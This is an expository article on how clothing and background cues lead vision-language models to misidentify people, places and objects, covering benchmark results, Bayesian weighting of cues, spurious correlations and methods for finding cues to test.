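# Confounding visual cues in image-based question answering: testing whether clothing or setting leads a model to the wrong entity

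## How a model answers a question about something it must first recognise

Visual question answering is the task of answering a question about an image. Vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, now do most of it. When the question concerns a particular person, place or object, the model must first work out who or what the image shows, and clothing or background can cause a mistake at that step. For instance, a model shown a photograph of a football fan in his club's shirt may answer as though he played for the club.

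Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) use this fan to illustrate how a feature can lead a model away from the right answer, in the list of limitations in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*. They did not try to separate the effect of such features from the rest of their results, so the effect is plausible but unmeasured.

The *target entity* is the particular person, place, object or kind of thing that the question is about, in this case the man in the photograph. A *cue* is any visible feature that changes how likely the model is to give a certain answer. The man's shirt, face and scarf may all be cues, as may the stadium behind him. A *misleading cue* (also *confounding cue*) does not define the target entity and points to a different one, the *rival entity*. For the fan, the rival might be the player whose name is on the back of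 the shirt or, if the question only asks what the man does for a living, "a footballer". Testers should write down the rival before they run the test, because something in the picture could explain almost any wrong answer afterwards.

### From image to answer

Most vision-language models have three parts. A *vision encoder* turns the image into numerical vectors. A small projection layer converts those vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with the question and writes the answer. In the notation of Cohen and colleagues, for an image $X_v$:

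$$Z_v = g(X_v), \qquad H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad \text{answer} = f([H_v, H_t])$$

Here $g$ is the encoder, $W$ the projection, $f$ the language model and $H_t$ the question converted into vectors. The vectors in $H_v$ are the *image tokens*. The language model receives these tokens instead of pixels and processes them like words placed before the question.

Muse Glimmer 30B, which Meta released in October 2026, is a current example. According to the Muse Glimmer team's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the encoder cuts a 448 × 448 pixel image into a 32 × 32 grid of 1,024 patches, each 14 pixels across. It processes the patches, then merges each 2 × 2 block into one, leaving 256 image tokens that each correspond to 28 × 28 pixels. Larger images get more tokens, up to 4,096. Qwen3-VL, a model family from late 2025, does the same 2 × 2 merging. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*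 (2025), it also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model, so that fine detail reaches the language model by a second route.

If the fan stands full length in a 448-pixel image, his face fills roughly three or four tokens and his shirt about fifteen. Filling more tokens does not by itself give the shirt more influence. But no token is labelled "face" or "shirt", and the encoder mixes information between patches before they become tokens, so the vector for the face may already contain some information about his clothes.

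Some models lack the three-part structure. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 that has no vision encoder. A single matrix multiplication turns each patch of 48 × 48 pixels into a vector, and the language model does the rest of the visual processing. To find where this happens, Ogata and Nakashima (2026), in *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, trained a simple linear classifier at every layer to tell 31 everyday concepts apart using only the model's internal vectors. For images, the classifier scored 8.4% at the input of Gemma 4 12B and 95.5% at layer 21. In Qwen3-VL, which has an encoder, it already scored 94.2% at the input. The early and middle layers of Gemma 4 12B do the work of an encoder, so a tester should check that a model has one before attributing an error to the encoder.

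### Recognition, recall and the PopVQA test

Cohen and colleagues use a question about the spouse of the actor Robin Williams to distinguish two steps in answering. If the question names Williams, the model only has to retrieve a stored fact about him, a step called *knowledge recall*. If the question refers to him only as the subject in the image, the model must also work out who the image shows, a step called *entity recognition*.

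A misleading shirt causes an error in recognition, but the user sees only the result of recall. If a model mistakes a fan for a player because of his shirt and is asked where the fan was born, it may correctly recall the player's birthplace. The user can't tell from the reply alone whether the model misidentified the fan or recognised him and retrieved the wrong town.

To separate the steps, Cohen and colleagues built PopVQA, a dataset of 15,395 entity-image pairs drawn from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. Celebrities make up 63.6% of the entities, landmarks 18%, paintings 14.6% and brand logos 3.8%. All are popular by page views, so a model is more likely to recognise them. Each comes with at least two factual questions.

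Before asking the factual questions, the researchers showed each model every image, asked it to name the subject, and kept only the entities it named correctly. They then asked the model the questions about these entities twice, once with the name in the text and once with the image in place of the name. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly for each entity, averaged over entities.

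| Model | Entities named | Accuracy from image | Accuracy from text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 925 | 0.276 | 0.453 | 0.177 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with CLIP encoder (2024) | 844 | 0.216 | 0.378 | 0.163 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with SigLIP encoder (2024) | 660 | 0.201 | 0.377 | 0.176 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B (2024) | 1,286 | 0.534 | 0.656 | 0.121 |
| Qwen2-VL (2024) | 3,143 | 0.433 | 0.476 | 0.043 |

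Every model answered less accurately from an image than from the subject's name in text, even though it had just identified the subject. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the language model finishes recognising the subject so late that few layers remain for recalling facts about it. The models often gave the subject's own name when asked for the subject's spouse, parent or child, which is consistent with this explanation.

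The rows are not strictly comparable, because each model answered questions only about the entities it had named. Qwen2-VL named more than three times as many entities as LLaVA-1.5-7B, so its questions probably cover more obscure ones. Its gap is small overall but varies considerably by type of entity. The gap was 0.125 for celebrities and 0.015 for landmarks, while for paintings Qwen2-VL did better from the image, 0.445 against 0.276. Cohen and colleagues think that seeing the painting allowed more informed guesses.

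If a model calls the fan by a player's name, it fails the naming test, and the procedure excludes him before measuring any gap. Most people misnamed because of a shirt must be excluded this way. The only ones who could remain are those whom the model names correctly when asked for a name but confuses with somebody else when asked for a fact. The filter suits Cohen and colleagues' question, which was about recall, but it means that the table above can't be used to measure the effect of misleading clothing.

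The recognition test excludes most entities, since LLaVA-1.5-7B named only 6% of them and Qwen2-VL 20%. People are excluded most often. LLaVA-1.5-7B named 294 of roughly 9,800 celebrities, about 3%, but 343 of some 585 brand logos. Cohen and colleagues do not break down the failures, so the excluded celebrities could include people whom the model mistook for a rival, described only as a man in a suit, or did not name for some other reason. A player whom the model correctly recognises mostly by his shirt, however, passes the test. The remaining images therefore tend to be ones in which clothing and setting point to the correct entity.

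### When the shirt supplies the answer

Cohen and colleagues also found that, for some entities, accuracy was higher from the image than from the name. Their example is a question about the language of a person pictured in the French national team's uniform. The uniform provided enough information for a correct answer when the name alone had not.

The model had already named this person in the naming test, so it could recognise the face or something else about the picture. But its answer to this question did not depend on recognition. The model might well give the same answer for a Portuguese supporter in the same uniform, and that answer would be wrong. Cohen and colleagues had tried to remove questions that can be answered from the image alone, such as eye colour, but they warned that a national jersey could still reveal an athlete's native language.

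Clothing can raise a model's score as well as lower it. If something visible makes the answer to a factual question easy to guess, a correct answer is weak evidence that the model recognised the entity.

Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, controlled for guessing more carefully. They kept a question only if the model could name the entity and could also answer when given both the image and the name. They then asked the question again with an uninformative image, such as random pixels, and discarded it if the model still answered correctly. This removes questions whose wording gives away the answer, but not those where a uniform does, because random pixels contain no uniform. On the remaining questions, seven models from the InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V families, which date from 2023, answered 84.70% correctly from text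 and 42.05% from the image.

That gap is much larger than PopVQA's, and it would be a mistake to assume that current models share it. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on 14 models, with 1,000 questions for each, again discarding every image whose subject the model misnamed. Eleven of the 14 were less accurate with the image, but the size of the loss varied widely. LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 30% with text to 19% with the image, while GPT-4o (2024) fell only from 77% to 73%. Gemma 3 27B (2025) scored 46% both ways, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2025) rose from 49% to 53%. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning first, GPT-4o reached 79% with either input. By 2025, the better models could recall facts almost as well from an image as from text, at least for entities they could name.

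### Errors without the naming filter

*Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, November 2026), which goes on to train models to look for distinctive details, begins with an error analysis that includes the misnamed entities. The analysis covers four models released in 2026: Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B. All four ran in thinking mode, so they wrote a *reasoning trace*, a text produced before the final answer.

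The questions came from ViQuAE, a dataset that Lerner, Ferret and colleagues (2022) introduced in *ViQuAE, a Dataset for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering about Named Entities*. They took written quiz questions, replaced the entity's name with a phrase such as "this man" or "this ocean liner", and added a picture of the entity from Wikimedia Commons. The dataset has about 3,700 questions on 2,400 entities, 43% of them human. Min and colleagues used the 1,257 questions in the test set.

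A separate language model, GPT-6 Luna, examined each wrong answer and its reasoning trace and judged whether the tested model had mistaken the entity for a different one. On average over the four models, 76.3% of the errors involved such a misrecognition. Min and colleagues then asked the question again with the entity's name in place of the image, and the models answered correctly in 84.9% of the misrecognition cases on average. In most of these cases, then, the model had the fact but had failed to recognise the entity. Multiplying the two averages suggests that roughly 65% of all errors both began with a wrong identification and disappeared once the model was given the name.

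One of their illustrations of such an error uses an aerial view of Syracuse University. In the failed trace, the model lists red-brick buildings, tree-lined lawns and a large white domed stadium, infers that these suggest a university in the Midwest, and settles on Northern Iowa. The setting may have misled the model, but the trace doesn't establish that the answer would have changed without the brick and lawns. The stadium is also the detail that identifies Syracuse in the successful trace.

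The same caution applies to the percentages. The judge decided whether the model settled on a wrong entity, but did not check whether the clothing or background pointed to that entity, and no one had named a rival entity beforehand. The follow-up with the name does not show whether those cues caused the error either. Replacing the picture with a name supplies the identity and removes every visual cue, so it would correct an error caused by a misleading jacket as well as one caused by a blurred face.

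ViQuAE is an imperfect test of whether clothing or setting leads a model to mistake a fan for a footballer. To comply with European data protection law, Lerner and colleagues kept only questions about people who had died, which rules out current footballers. The wording of a question can also help a model recognise the person. One question asks which constituency "this man" represented when he was Prime Minister, and Lerner and colleagues note that this narrows the candidates from millions of people to a few hundred.

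Two scores from Min and colleagues suggest how much such help may matter. On the same 1,257 test images, Qwen3.5-9B named the entity 41.6% of the time when asked only to identify it, but answered 55.9% of the factual questions correctly. At least 14% of its answers were therefore correct even though it had failed to name the entity in the same image. Some of these correct answers must come from hints in the question and some from lucky or informed guesses, but the published figures do not separate the two. They also do not break down the misrecognitions by cause. Finding out how many came from clothing or setting would require images of the same target with and without the cue.

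## When clothing and setting are good evidence and when they mislead

Misleading cues are hard to separate from the target because they usually appear with it. Press photographs of a footballer mostly show him in his club's kit, often in a stadium. A model trained on such pictures can name him correctly from his face, his shirt or the setting, so the training does little to make it rely on the face. Only an unusual picture, such as one of an actor in the same shirt, shows which feature the model relied on.

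It doesn't follow that a model should ignore shirts. In most pictures they help, and a short calculation shows how much weight they deserve.

### Weighing a shirt against a face

Suppose that a photograph shows either player A or actor B. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, takes a convenient form when written in odds:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{face, shirt})}{P(B \mid \text{face, shirt})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{face} \mid A)}{P(\text{face} \mid B)} \times \frac{P(\text{shirt} \mid A)}{P(\text{shirt} \mid B)}$$

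The first fraction on the right gives the *prior odds*, which compare how often A and B turn up before anyone looks at the picture. The other two are *likelihood ratios*. The last one compares how often the shirt appears in photographs of A and of B.

In this example with invented numbers, players A and B are equally likely before the photograph is considered. The face looks more like B's and favours him by 20 to 1. A wears the club shirt in 60% of his photographs and B in 1% of his, so the shirt favours A by 60 to 1. Multiplying gives 1 × 1/20 × 60 = 3, so the odds are 3 to 1 for A, a probability of 75%.

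If the man is in fact B, a careful reasoner who knows all these figures also gives the wrong name, despite making no mistake in reasoning. A would be the right answer for three in four photographs with exactly this evidence, and this photograph is one of the rest.

Now suppose that someone hands out shirts at random before the photograph is taken. The photograph could be identical to the one that favoured A, but A and B now wear the club shirt equally often, so the shirt has a likelihood ratio of 1 and carries no information about who the man is. The answer then depends on the face, which makes B the right answer at odds of 20 to 1.

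The multiplication is valid only if the cues are independent once the man's identity is fixed, which is a reasonable assumption for a face and a shirt but not for a shirt and a stadium.

### Counting related cues twice

Suppose that the picture also shows a stadium, and that stadiums appear ten times as often in photographs of A as in photographs of B. It is tempting to multiply by ten again. But suppose also that both men wear the shirt mainly to matches, so that whichever of them has it on is equally likely to be in a stadium. The correct factor takes the shirt as already known:

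$$\frac{P(\text{stadium} \mid \text{shirt}, A)}{P(\text{stadium} \mid \text{shirt}, B)} = 1$$

The stadium adds no evidence, so the odds stay at 3 to 1. A model that treats the stadium as independent evidence raises them to 30 to 1. In every row below, the face favours B by 20 to 1.

| Invented situation | Shirt, A to B | Stadium, A to B | Final odds | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B rarely wears the shirt | 60 to 1 | none in picture | 3 to 1 for A | 75% |
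| B is a fan and wears it in 10% of his photographs | 6 to 1 | none in picture | 10 to 3 for B | 23% |
| Shirts handed out at random | 1 to 1 | none in picture | 20 to 1 for B | 5% |
| Stadium counted correctly | 60 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 for A | 75% |
| Stadium counted as independent | 60 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 30 to 1 for A | 97% |

Here double counting inflates the model's confidence without changing the name it gives, but in other cases it can change the name too. If a sharper image of the face favoured B by 100 to 1, the correct odds would be 5 to 3 for B, but counting the stadium twice would make them 6 to 1 for A.

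Real cues usually overlap only in part. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give the standard formula for a simple case. If $k$ measurements have normally distributed errors of equal variance, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the measurements together are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Two measurements with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.33, and two perfect copies are worth one.

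Shao and colleagues tested whether language models make this kind of adjustment with written reports instead of pictures. Each puzzle had two sources with three reports apiece, and each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. At a dependence of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source were worth 1.702 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 weighted them at 1.700 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 1.702, while Claude Haiku 5.5, which ran without thinking, weighted them at 2.640. When the three reports were completely dependent, and so worth only one, Haiku weighted them at 2.914, close to the value of three independent reports.

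The best models of 2026 can avoid double counting when told in the prompt that the clues are dependent. A photograph comes with no such statement, so the model must already have learned how often particular shirts and stadiums appear together. A good result on written reports doesn't show that it has.

Discounting related evidence too heavily is also an error. When Shao and colleagues told the models to count each source only once, the mean squared distance between the correct probability and the answers of Opus 5.5 and Sol rose by 0.044 in cases where the reports were independent. Similarly, telling a model to always ignore backgrounds would lose evidence whenever the background is informative.

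### The population and the question

The ratio of 60 to 1 describes one collection of photographs, and the shirt's value as evidence changes with the collection. In an archive of match photographs taken from the touchline, a man in the club's kit is very probably a player, but in pictures that supporters upload from the stands, he almost certainly isn't. A tester who reports that a shirt misled a model therefore needs to say which population of images the test represents.

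Whether a visual cue is good evidence depends just as much on the question. The man's shirt is close to decisive evidence of which club he supports, but it only narrows down who he is. *MM-SPUBENCH* (2024), a test set for vision-language models, accounts for this by dividing image features into core features, which are essential to the desired response; spurious features, which are not; and noise. In its example, a boot is held over a bathroom sink near a bottle of mouthwash. When asked what the upright item was, a model answered "a container for liquids". The mouthwash is a spurious feature for that question, but it would be good evidence if the question were about the room.

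Labels can hide this dependence. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) discusses a picture of a person proudly holding up a fish. The picture's only label in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, is "tench", and the thousand available labels don't include "angler". Only the fish counts as relevant under that scheme, although the photographer probably thought the picture was of the person.

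### Details that identify the target

Some details are much stronger evidence of identity than a shirt. In their 2026 study of recognition errors, Min and colleagues use the term *entity-recall clues* for distinctive visual details that bring the right entity to mind. One example is a painting of two bearded men in a dim study. In a failed reasoning trace, the model describes the robes and the pose and identifies the picture as *The Two Doctors*. In a successful trace, it detects two keys beside the seated man, the traditional attribute of Saint Peter, and correctly names Saints Peter and Paul.

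The white stadium in their aerial view of Syracuse University works in a similar way. Several campuses have a large domed stadium, so it identifies Syracuse only if the model recognises it as the Carrier Dome. The red brick and tree-lined lawns have a likelihood ratio near 1 between any two such universities, so they gave the model no good reason to prefer Northern Iowa.

Min and colleagues measured how much such details help. They took reasoning traces that had ended in a wrong entity, on questions the same model sometimes answered correctly, and inserted a sentence giving either a clue or a general description of the image just before the first wrong guess. Compared with inserting nothing, a clue raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points and a description raised it by 2.1. When the sentence came just after the wrong guess, a clue raised accuracy by 7.2 points and a description lowered it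 by 0.7.

The researchers knew the right answer, and they kept each of these clues only if another model, given the clue without the image, named the correct entity. A model in use has no such filter. A player's name on the back of a fan's shirt also points to one person, but the wrong one. The filter would discard that clue, whereas a model looking at a new photograph might give it as much weight as the keys.

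The dome is better evidence than the shirt because another entity is less likely to have it. No other university has the Carrier Dome, but anyone can buy a shirt. The keys fall between the two. In religious painting, they conventionally identify Peter, but in a photograph of an actor playing Peter on stage, they identify the role but not the actor.

### Confounders and spurious correlations

The word "confounding" has a stricter meaning in causal inference, the part of statistics that studies cause and effect. The textbook example of a *confounder* is a common cause of two variables. For example, match days lead people both to go to stadiums and to wear club shirts. This would produce a correlation between the two even if wearing a shirt had no effect on whether people go to stadiums, so any estimate of that effect has to account for match days.

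Statisticians traditionally defined a confounder as a variable that precedes the exposure (the supposed cause) and is associated with both the exposure and the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, explain that this definition fails because adjusting for some variables that fit it creates bias instead of removing it. They propose that a variable $C$ is a confounder if there is a set of other pre-exposure variables $X$ such that adjusting for $X$ and $C$ together removes the confounding, but adjusting for any smaller subset of them does not.

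By this definition, the fan's shirt isn't a confounder in a test of whether shirts change a model's answers. The shirt is the exposure, and the answer is the outcome. Distance from the camera could be a confounder. Suppose the pictures with shirts come from football grounds, where faces are small, and the pictures without them come from portrait sessions. Anyone comparing the two sets would then attribute errors to the shirts that the small faces caused. In the phrase "confounding cue", the word "confounding" doesn't have this causal meaning.

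"Spurious correlation" also has a strict and a loose meaning. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the subject, defines the statistical sense as an apparent relationship between two variables that is coincidental or due to an external variable. Such a correlation can still be useful. Bell and Wang point out that the phase of the moon governs both the tides and the brightness of the night, so a bright night helps to predict the tide even though neither affects the other. Playing for a club, by contrast, causes a man to wear its shirt, but the shirt can still mislead.

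Machine-learning researchers mostly use "spurious" loosely. Bell and Wang examined 287 papers and found that 126 judged a correlation by whether it generalises to new data, 104 by whether it is relevant to the task, and only 12 by whether it is causal. In this looser sense, the link between shirt and player is spurious because it is common in training data but doesn't hold in general. Bell and Wang add that researchers rarely specify which new data they mean, and that no correlation holds in every possible population. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looks at correlations that are relevant but not generally reliable, such as the one between umbrellas and rain, which can lead a model to call a visibly sunny day rainy. The link between the fan's shirt and the player fits this description well.

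### Weak evidence against a strong scene

A cue has the most influence when the target is hard to make out. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) describes this idea for questions about whether an object is present. It divides the image $I$ into the region containing the queried object and the surrounding context, and treats the model's task as estimating $P(a \mid q, I)$, the probability of the answer $a$ ("yes" or "no") given the question $q$ and the image.

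If the region alone leaves "yes" and "no" about equally likely, the context determines the answer. In a picture from Li and colleagues that shows a train in an office, GPT-5 (2025) found the computer mouse, which belongs there, and missed the train. In a baseball scene without a ball, it reported a ball. Li and colleagues trace this tendency to training data in which objects and scenes mostly match, and to scoring that rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty.

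The odds calculation gives the same result for the fan. If blur reduces the face's support for B from 20 to 1 to 2 to 1, the shirt's 60 to 1 support for A leaves odds of 30 to 1 for A. Double counting the stadium also gave 30 to 1, but here the confidence is justified. This makes the account in *ORIC* less convincing as an explanation of faulty reasoning. Li and colleagues found that models do worse on incongruous scenes, but a perfectly calibrated reasoner would too. To show that a model relies too much on context, a tester has to know how much reliance is justified.

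### Backgrounds in earlier image classifiers

Researchers found this problem in image classifiers, which assign a label from a fixed list, before vision-language models were common. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed that a commercial system recognised cows in alpine pastures but missed them on beaches. They then trained a classifier on animal photographs from fixed, motion-triggered cameras. Its error rate was 19.06% at the locations in its training data and 41.04% at new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced these rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. The scenery was therefore only part of the problem, since lighting and viewpoint also change with location and cropping does not remove their effects.

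In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) isolated the effect of the background by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. Their dataset, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training images, of which only 56 show a waterbird on land. A classifier trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% accuracy on average but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

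Waterbirds is also a real example of a cue whose value depends on the population. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A water background is therefore 19 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the ratio is 1 and the association the classifier learned from the training images is no help.

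Newer models still depend on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 image-recognition models, including CLIP, whose encoder many vision-language models use. They cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasted them onto backgrounds from other classes. Accuracy fell steadily as the background became less related to the object, by 9 to 19 percentage points from the most to the least similar pairings. But some backgrounds, more often scenes of human environments than of nature, gave better results with unrelated objects, so a tester can't assume that an unusual setting will always lower accuracy.

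### Is using context simply good inference?

One could object that relying on clothing or setting is not a fault. A model that names player A when the odds favour A by 3 to 1 has made the best guess from the available evidence, and a test built from rare photographs counts that guess as an error. There is good evidence that context helps in ordinary use. When Bersch and colleagues placed objects on neutral backgrounds, accuracy fell by 12 to 16 points. Given only the background, with the object erased, six representative models named the missing object 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among a thousand classes. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved for a class of regression models that learning a spurious correlation can improve performance on data like the training data. Yang and colleagues found that training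 Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) to resist misleading cues lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by about 14%. That loss is consistent with context being useful, though part of it may have come from training on synthetic images.

The objection succeeds against anyone who treats a single wrong answer as proof of bad reasoning. As a defence of actual models it assumes that they give each cue its proper weight, and experiments suggest that they often don't. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, accept that the best possible classifier makes some use of any correlated cue. They measure only the excess:

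$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

In their experiments, neural networks relied too much on features that were easy to extract, even when other features predicted the label better. A difference in size alone could cause this. They trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both gave information about the label. When the circle covered four times the area of the square, the network relied more on the circle's colour even when the square's colour predicted the label better. The fan's shirt covers roughly four times as much of the picture as his face, which is a reason to suspect that models rely too much on shirts, though results from a small network trained on coloured shapes can't establish this for a current vision-language model.

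Vision-language models also depart from the ideal when a text and an image disagree. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four small open models questions such as the colour of the sky, with a passage supporting one answer and a picture supporting another. They degraded each source by degrees and fitted the models' preferences with the odds rule in logarithmic form, where multiplication becomes addition:

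$$s = \pi_0 + \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V$$

Here $s$ is the model's final log-odds, $\pi_0$ is its prior, and $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the evidence from text and image, measured by showing the model one source at a time. For a calibrated reasoner with independent sources, the weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ would both equal 1. Fitted weights predicted the answers much better than equal ones, explaining 69% to 86% of the variation. Qwen3.5-4B gave text only 0.56 to 0.68 times as much weight as the image, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave text more weight than the image on most of the data. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. In its tests, models gave the image an average weight of 0.01 to 0.49, while their error rates implied an ideal weight of 0.15 to 0.54.

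These studies tested conflicts between text and images, but none tested conflicts between clothing and faces. They do show that a model can combine evidence in an orderly way and still give one source the wrong weight. Whether it gives clothing too much weight needs to be measured.

The right weight for clothing and setting depends on the population. A model tuned to press photographs will often misidentify supporters who use it, and its accuracy on touchline pictures doesn't help them. The user has usually seen the shirt too. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses a person who treats an AI's signal as independent of her own when the two overlap, and so counts the shared evidence twice. Someone who half suspects from the shirt that the man is a player may take the model's answer that he is player A as confirmation, when the model has only reacted to the same shirt.

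## Finding the cues worth testing

A photograph of the fan might show a shirt, a scarf, a tattoo, a beer cup, floodlights and a row of other supporters. Testing any one of these properly takes matched images with and without it, so a tester has to choose a few. There are three ways to find candidates, and each finds cues that the others miss. A tester can count how often each feature appears with each entity, compare a model's answers on images with and without a suspected cue, or collect the model's mistakes and work back to their causes.

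### Counting what appears together

If a model links a shirt to a player because the two often appear together in its training data, counting how often they do so should help to predict the link. Counting is cheap, and it needs no access to the model. Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench*, counted in this way to decide which objects to alter in a test of hallucination, meaning answers that don't match the picture. Their counts came from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people labelled objects, attributes and relations. For an object $o$ and an attribute $a$, they calculated

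$$P(a \mid o) = \frac{C(o \cap a)}{C(o)}$$

where $C(o)$ is the number of times the object occurs and $C(o \cap a)$ the number of times it occurs with that attribute. They ranked each object's attributes by this probability and took the top three. They then kept a pair only if it occurred at least 50 times and had a probability of at least 0.2. Without the minimum count, an object that occurred twice and was red both times would have a probability of 1.

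For each pair of objects, they calculated the probability of each object appearing given the other, and kept the pair if either probability was at least 0.2. The two probabilities can differ because a rare object may nearly always appear beside a common one, even though the common one usually appears without it.

The direction of the conditional probability matters for the fan too. $P(\text{shirt} \mid \text{player A})$ measures how often A wears the shirt, not how strongly the shirt indicates A. Suppose A appears in 200 of 10,000 sports photographs, with grass behind him in 150 and the club shirt on in 120. Grass has the higher conditional probability, at 75% against 60%. But if grass appears in 4,000 of the 10,000 photographs and the shirt in 400, grass is 1.9 times as common in pictures of A as in the whole collection, and the shirt is 15 times as common.

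The logarithm of this ratio is called *pointwise mutual information*:

$$\text{PMI}(o, a) = \log \frac{P(a \mid o)}{P(a)}$$

*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) ranks accompanying objects by this measure and keeps the top five for each target. The measure correctly puts the shirt first in the example, but it has the opposite weakness of overrating rare features. A dog that appeared in only one photograph in the collection, beside A, would score 50 times the base rate and rank above the shirt. A tester can avoid this by combining pointwise mutual information with a minimum count like the one in *ReactBench*.

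Counts from one dataset may not match what a model learned. Visual Genome labels kinds of things, such as "man" and "shirt", so it provides no counts for player A. Its labels also depend on what the annotators noticed. Vision-language models learn from far larger collections of web images and text. Yang and colleagues, who built the SpuriVerse test set, consider it impractical to label every possible misleading feature in data of that size.

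A model can also rely on a feature that rarely appears with the target in the images the tester counts. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) pooled images from ImageNet, Visual Genome and LVIS to reduce the bias of any single dataset. It then searched for features that an ImageNet-trained classifier relied on but that rarely appeared with the target in the pooled images. The search found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which counting in the pooled images would have missed.

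Even accurate counts show only that a model had the chance to learn a link, so a tester has to look at the model's answers to find out whether it uses the cue. Zhou and colleagues erased one object from each frequent pair, such as the wheels under a skateboard, and asked 13 open models about the missing object. When the models answered directly, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct (2025) was the most accurate, at 64.5%. This score can't show whether frequent pairs mislead a model more than rare ones, because all the pairs had passed the same thresholds. Many of the questions were also deliberately leading.

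### Ranking images by a suspected cue

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, automated a search that does use the model's answers. It works on ordinary photographs and needs labels only for the target. For a target such as a fire hydrant, it has five steps:

1. GPT-4 lists 32 objects or background elements that commonly appear in pictures of a fire hydrant but are not part of one.
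2. The program removes duplicates, and GPT-4 answers a series of filter questions. These remove features that are parts of the target, look too much like it or almost always accompany it, as well as features that a detector can't find, such as sunlight.
3. OWLv2, a program that finds objects from a written description, searches every image for each remaining cue. The image's score for a cue is the highest confidence with which OWLv2 detects it, or zero if it detects nothing.
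4. For each cue, the program ranks the images by score and takes the $K$ highest and the $K$ lowest. $K$ is 50 or 100, depending on the dataset.
5. The model under test answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about whether each of these images contains a fire hydrant.

If every image contains the target, the result is a gap in accuracy:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{top } K} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{bottom } K}$$

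A large positive gap suggests that the cue helps the model recognise the target. The same procedure on images without the target measures false detections, such as a hydrant that isn't there. For each target, Hosseini and colleagues report the cue with the largest gap.

The table gives averages over the 80 object types labelled in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The final version of the paper includes a 2026 model, Qwen3.5-9B.

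| Model | Accuracy with cue | Accuracy without cue | False detections without cue | False detections with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 88.0% | 67.6% | 1.4% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) | 95.3% | 80.1% | 1.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B (2024) | 95.0% | 80.0% | 3.8% | 18.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B (2024) | 95.6% | 79.6% | 2.7% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 96.9% | 86.4% | 0.3% | 6.8% |

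On COCO, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 20.4 percentage points without the cue, and its false detections rose eightfold when the cue was present. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, its false detections rose from 0.2% to 5.2%. Qwen3.5-9B did better on COCO, but on the ImageNet classes its false detections rose from 1.9% to 18.8%, the highest rate of the five models.

The detector seems reliable enough. People who checked a sample of the top and bottom images agreed with OWLv2 about 93% of the time on COCO and 89% on ImageNet. The list of candidate cues is less certain. When Hosseini and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B for cues instead, about 62% of the suggestions for COCO closely resembled one of GPT-4's. They consider this substantial overlap, but more than a third of the suggestions were new, so asking several models is worthwhile.

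These models can suggest only cues they predict will matter. *SPELUNKA* (2026) uses automatic captions of the images themselves to look for unanticipated associations, without labelled groups.

### How much of the gap is real?

Reporting only the largest of many gaps makes the effect look bigger than it is. Suppose a cue has no effect and accuracy is 80% throughout. With 100 images at each end of the ranking, the difference in accuracy between the two ends still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points. The largest of 16 such differences will average about 10 points.

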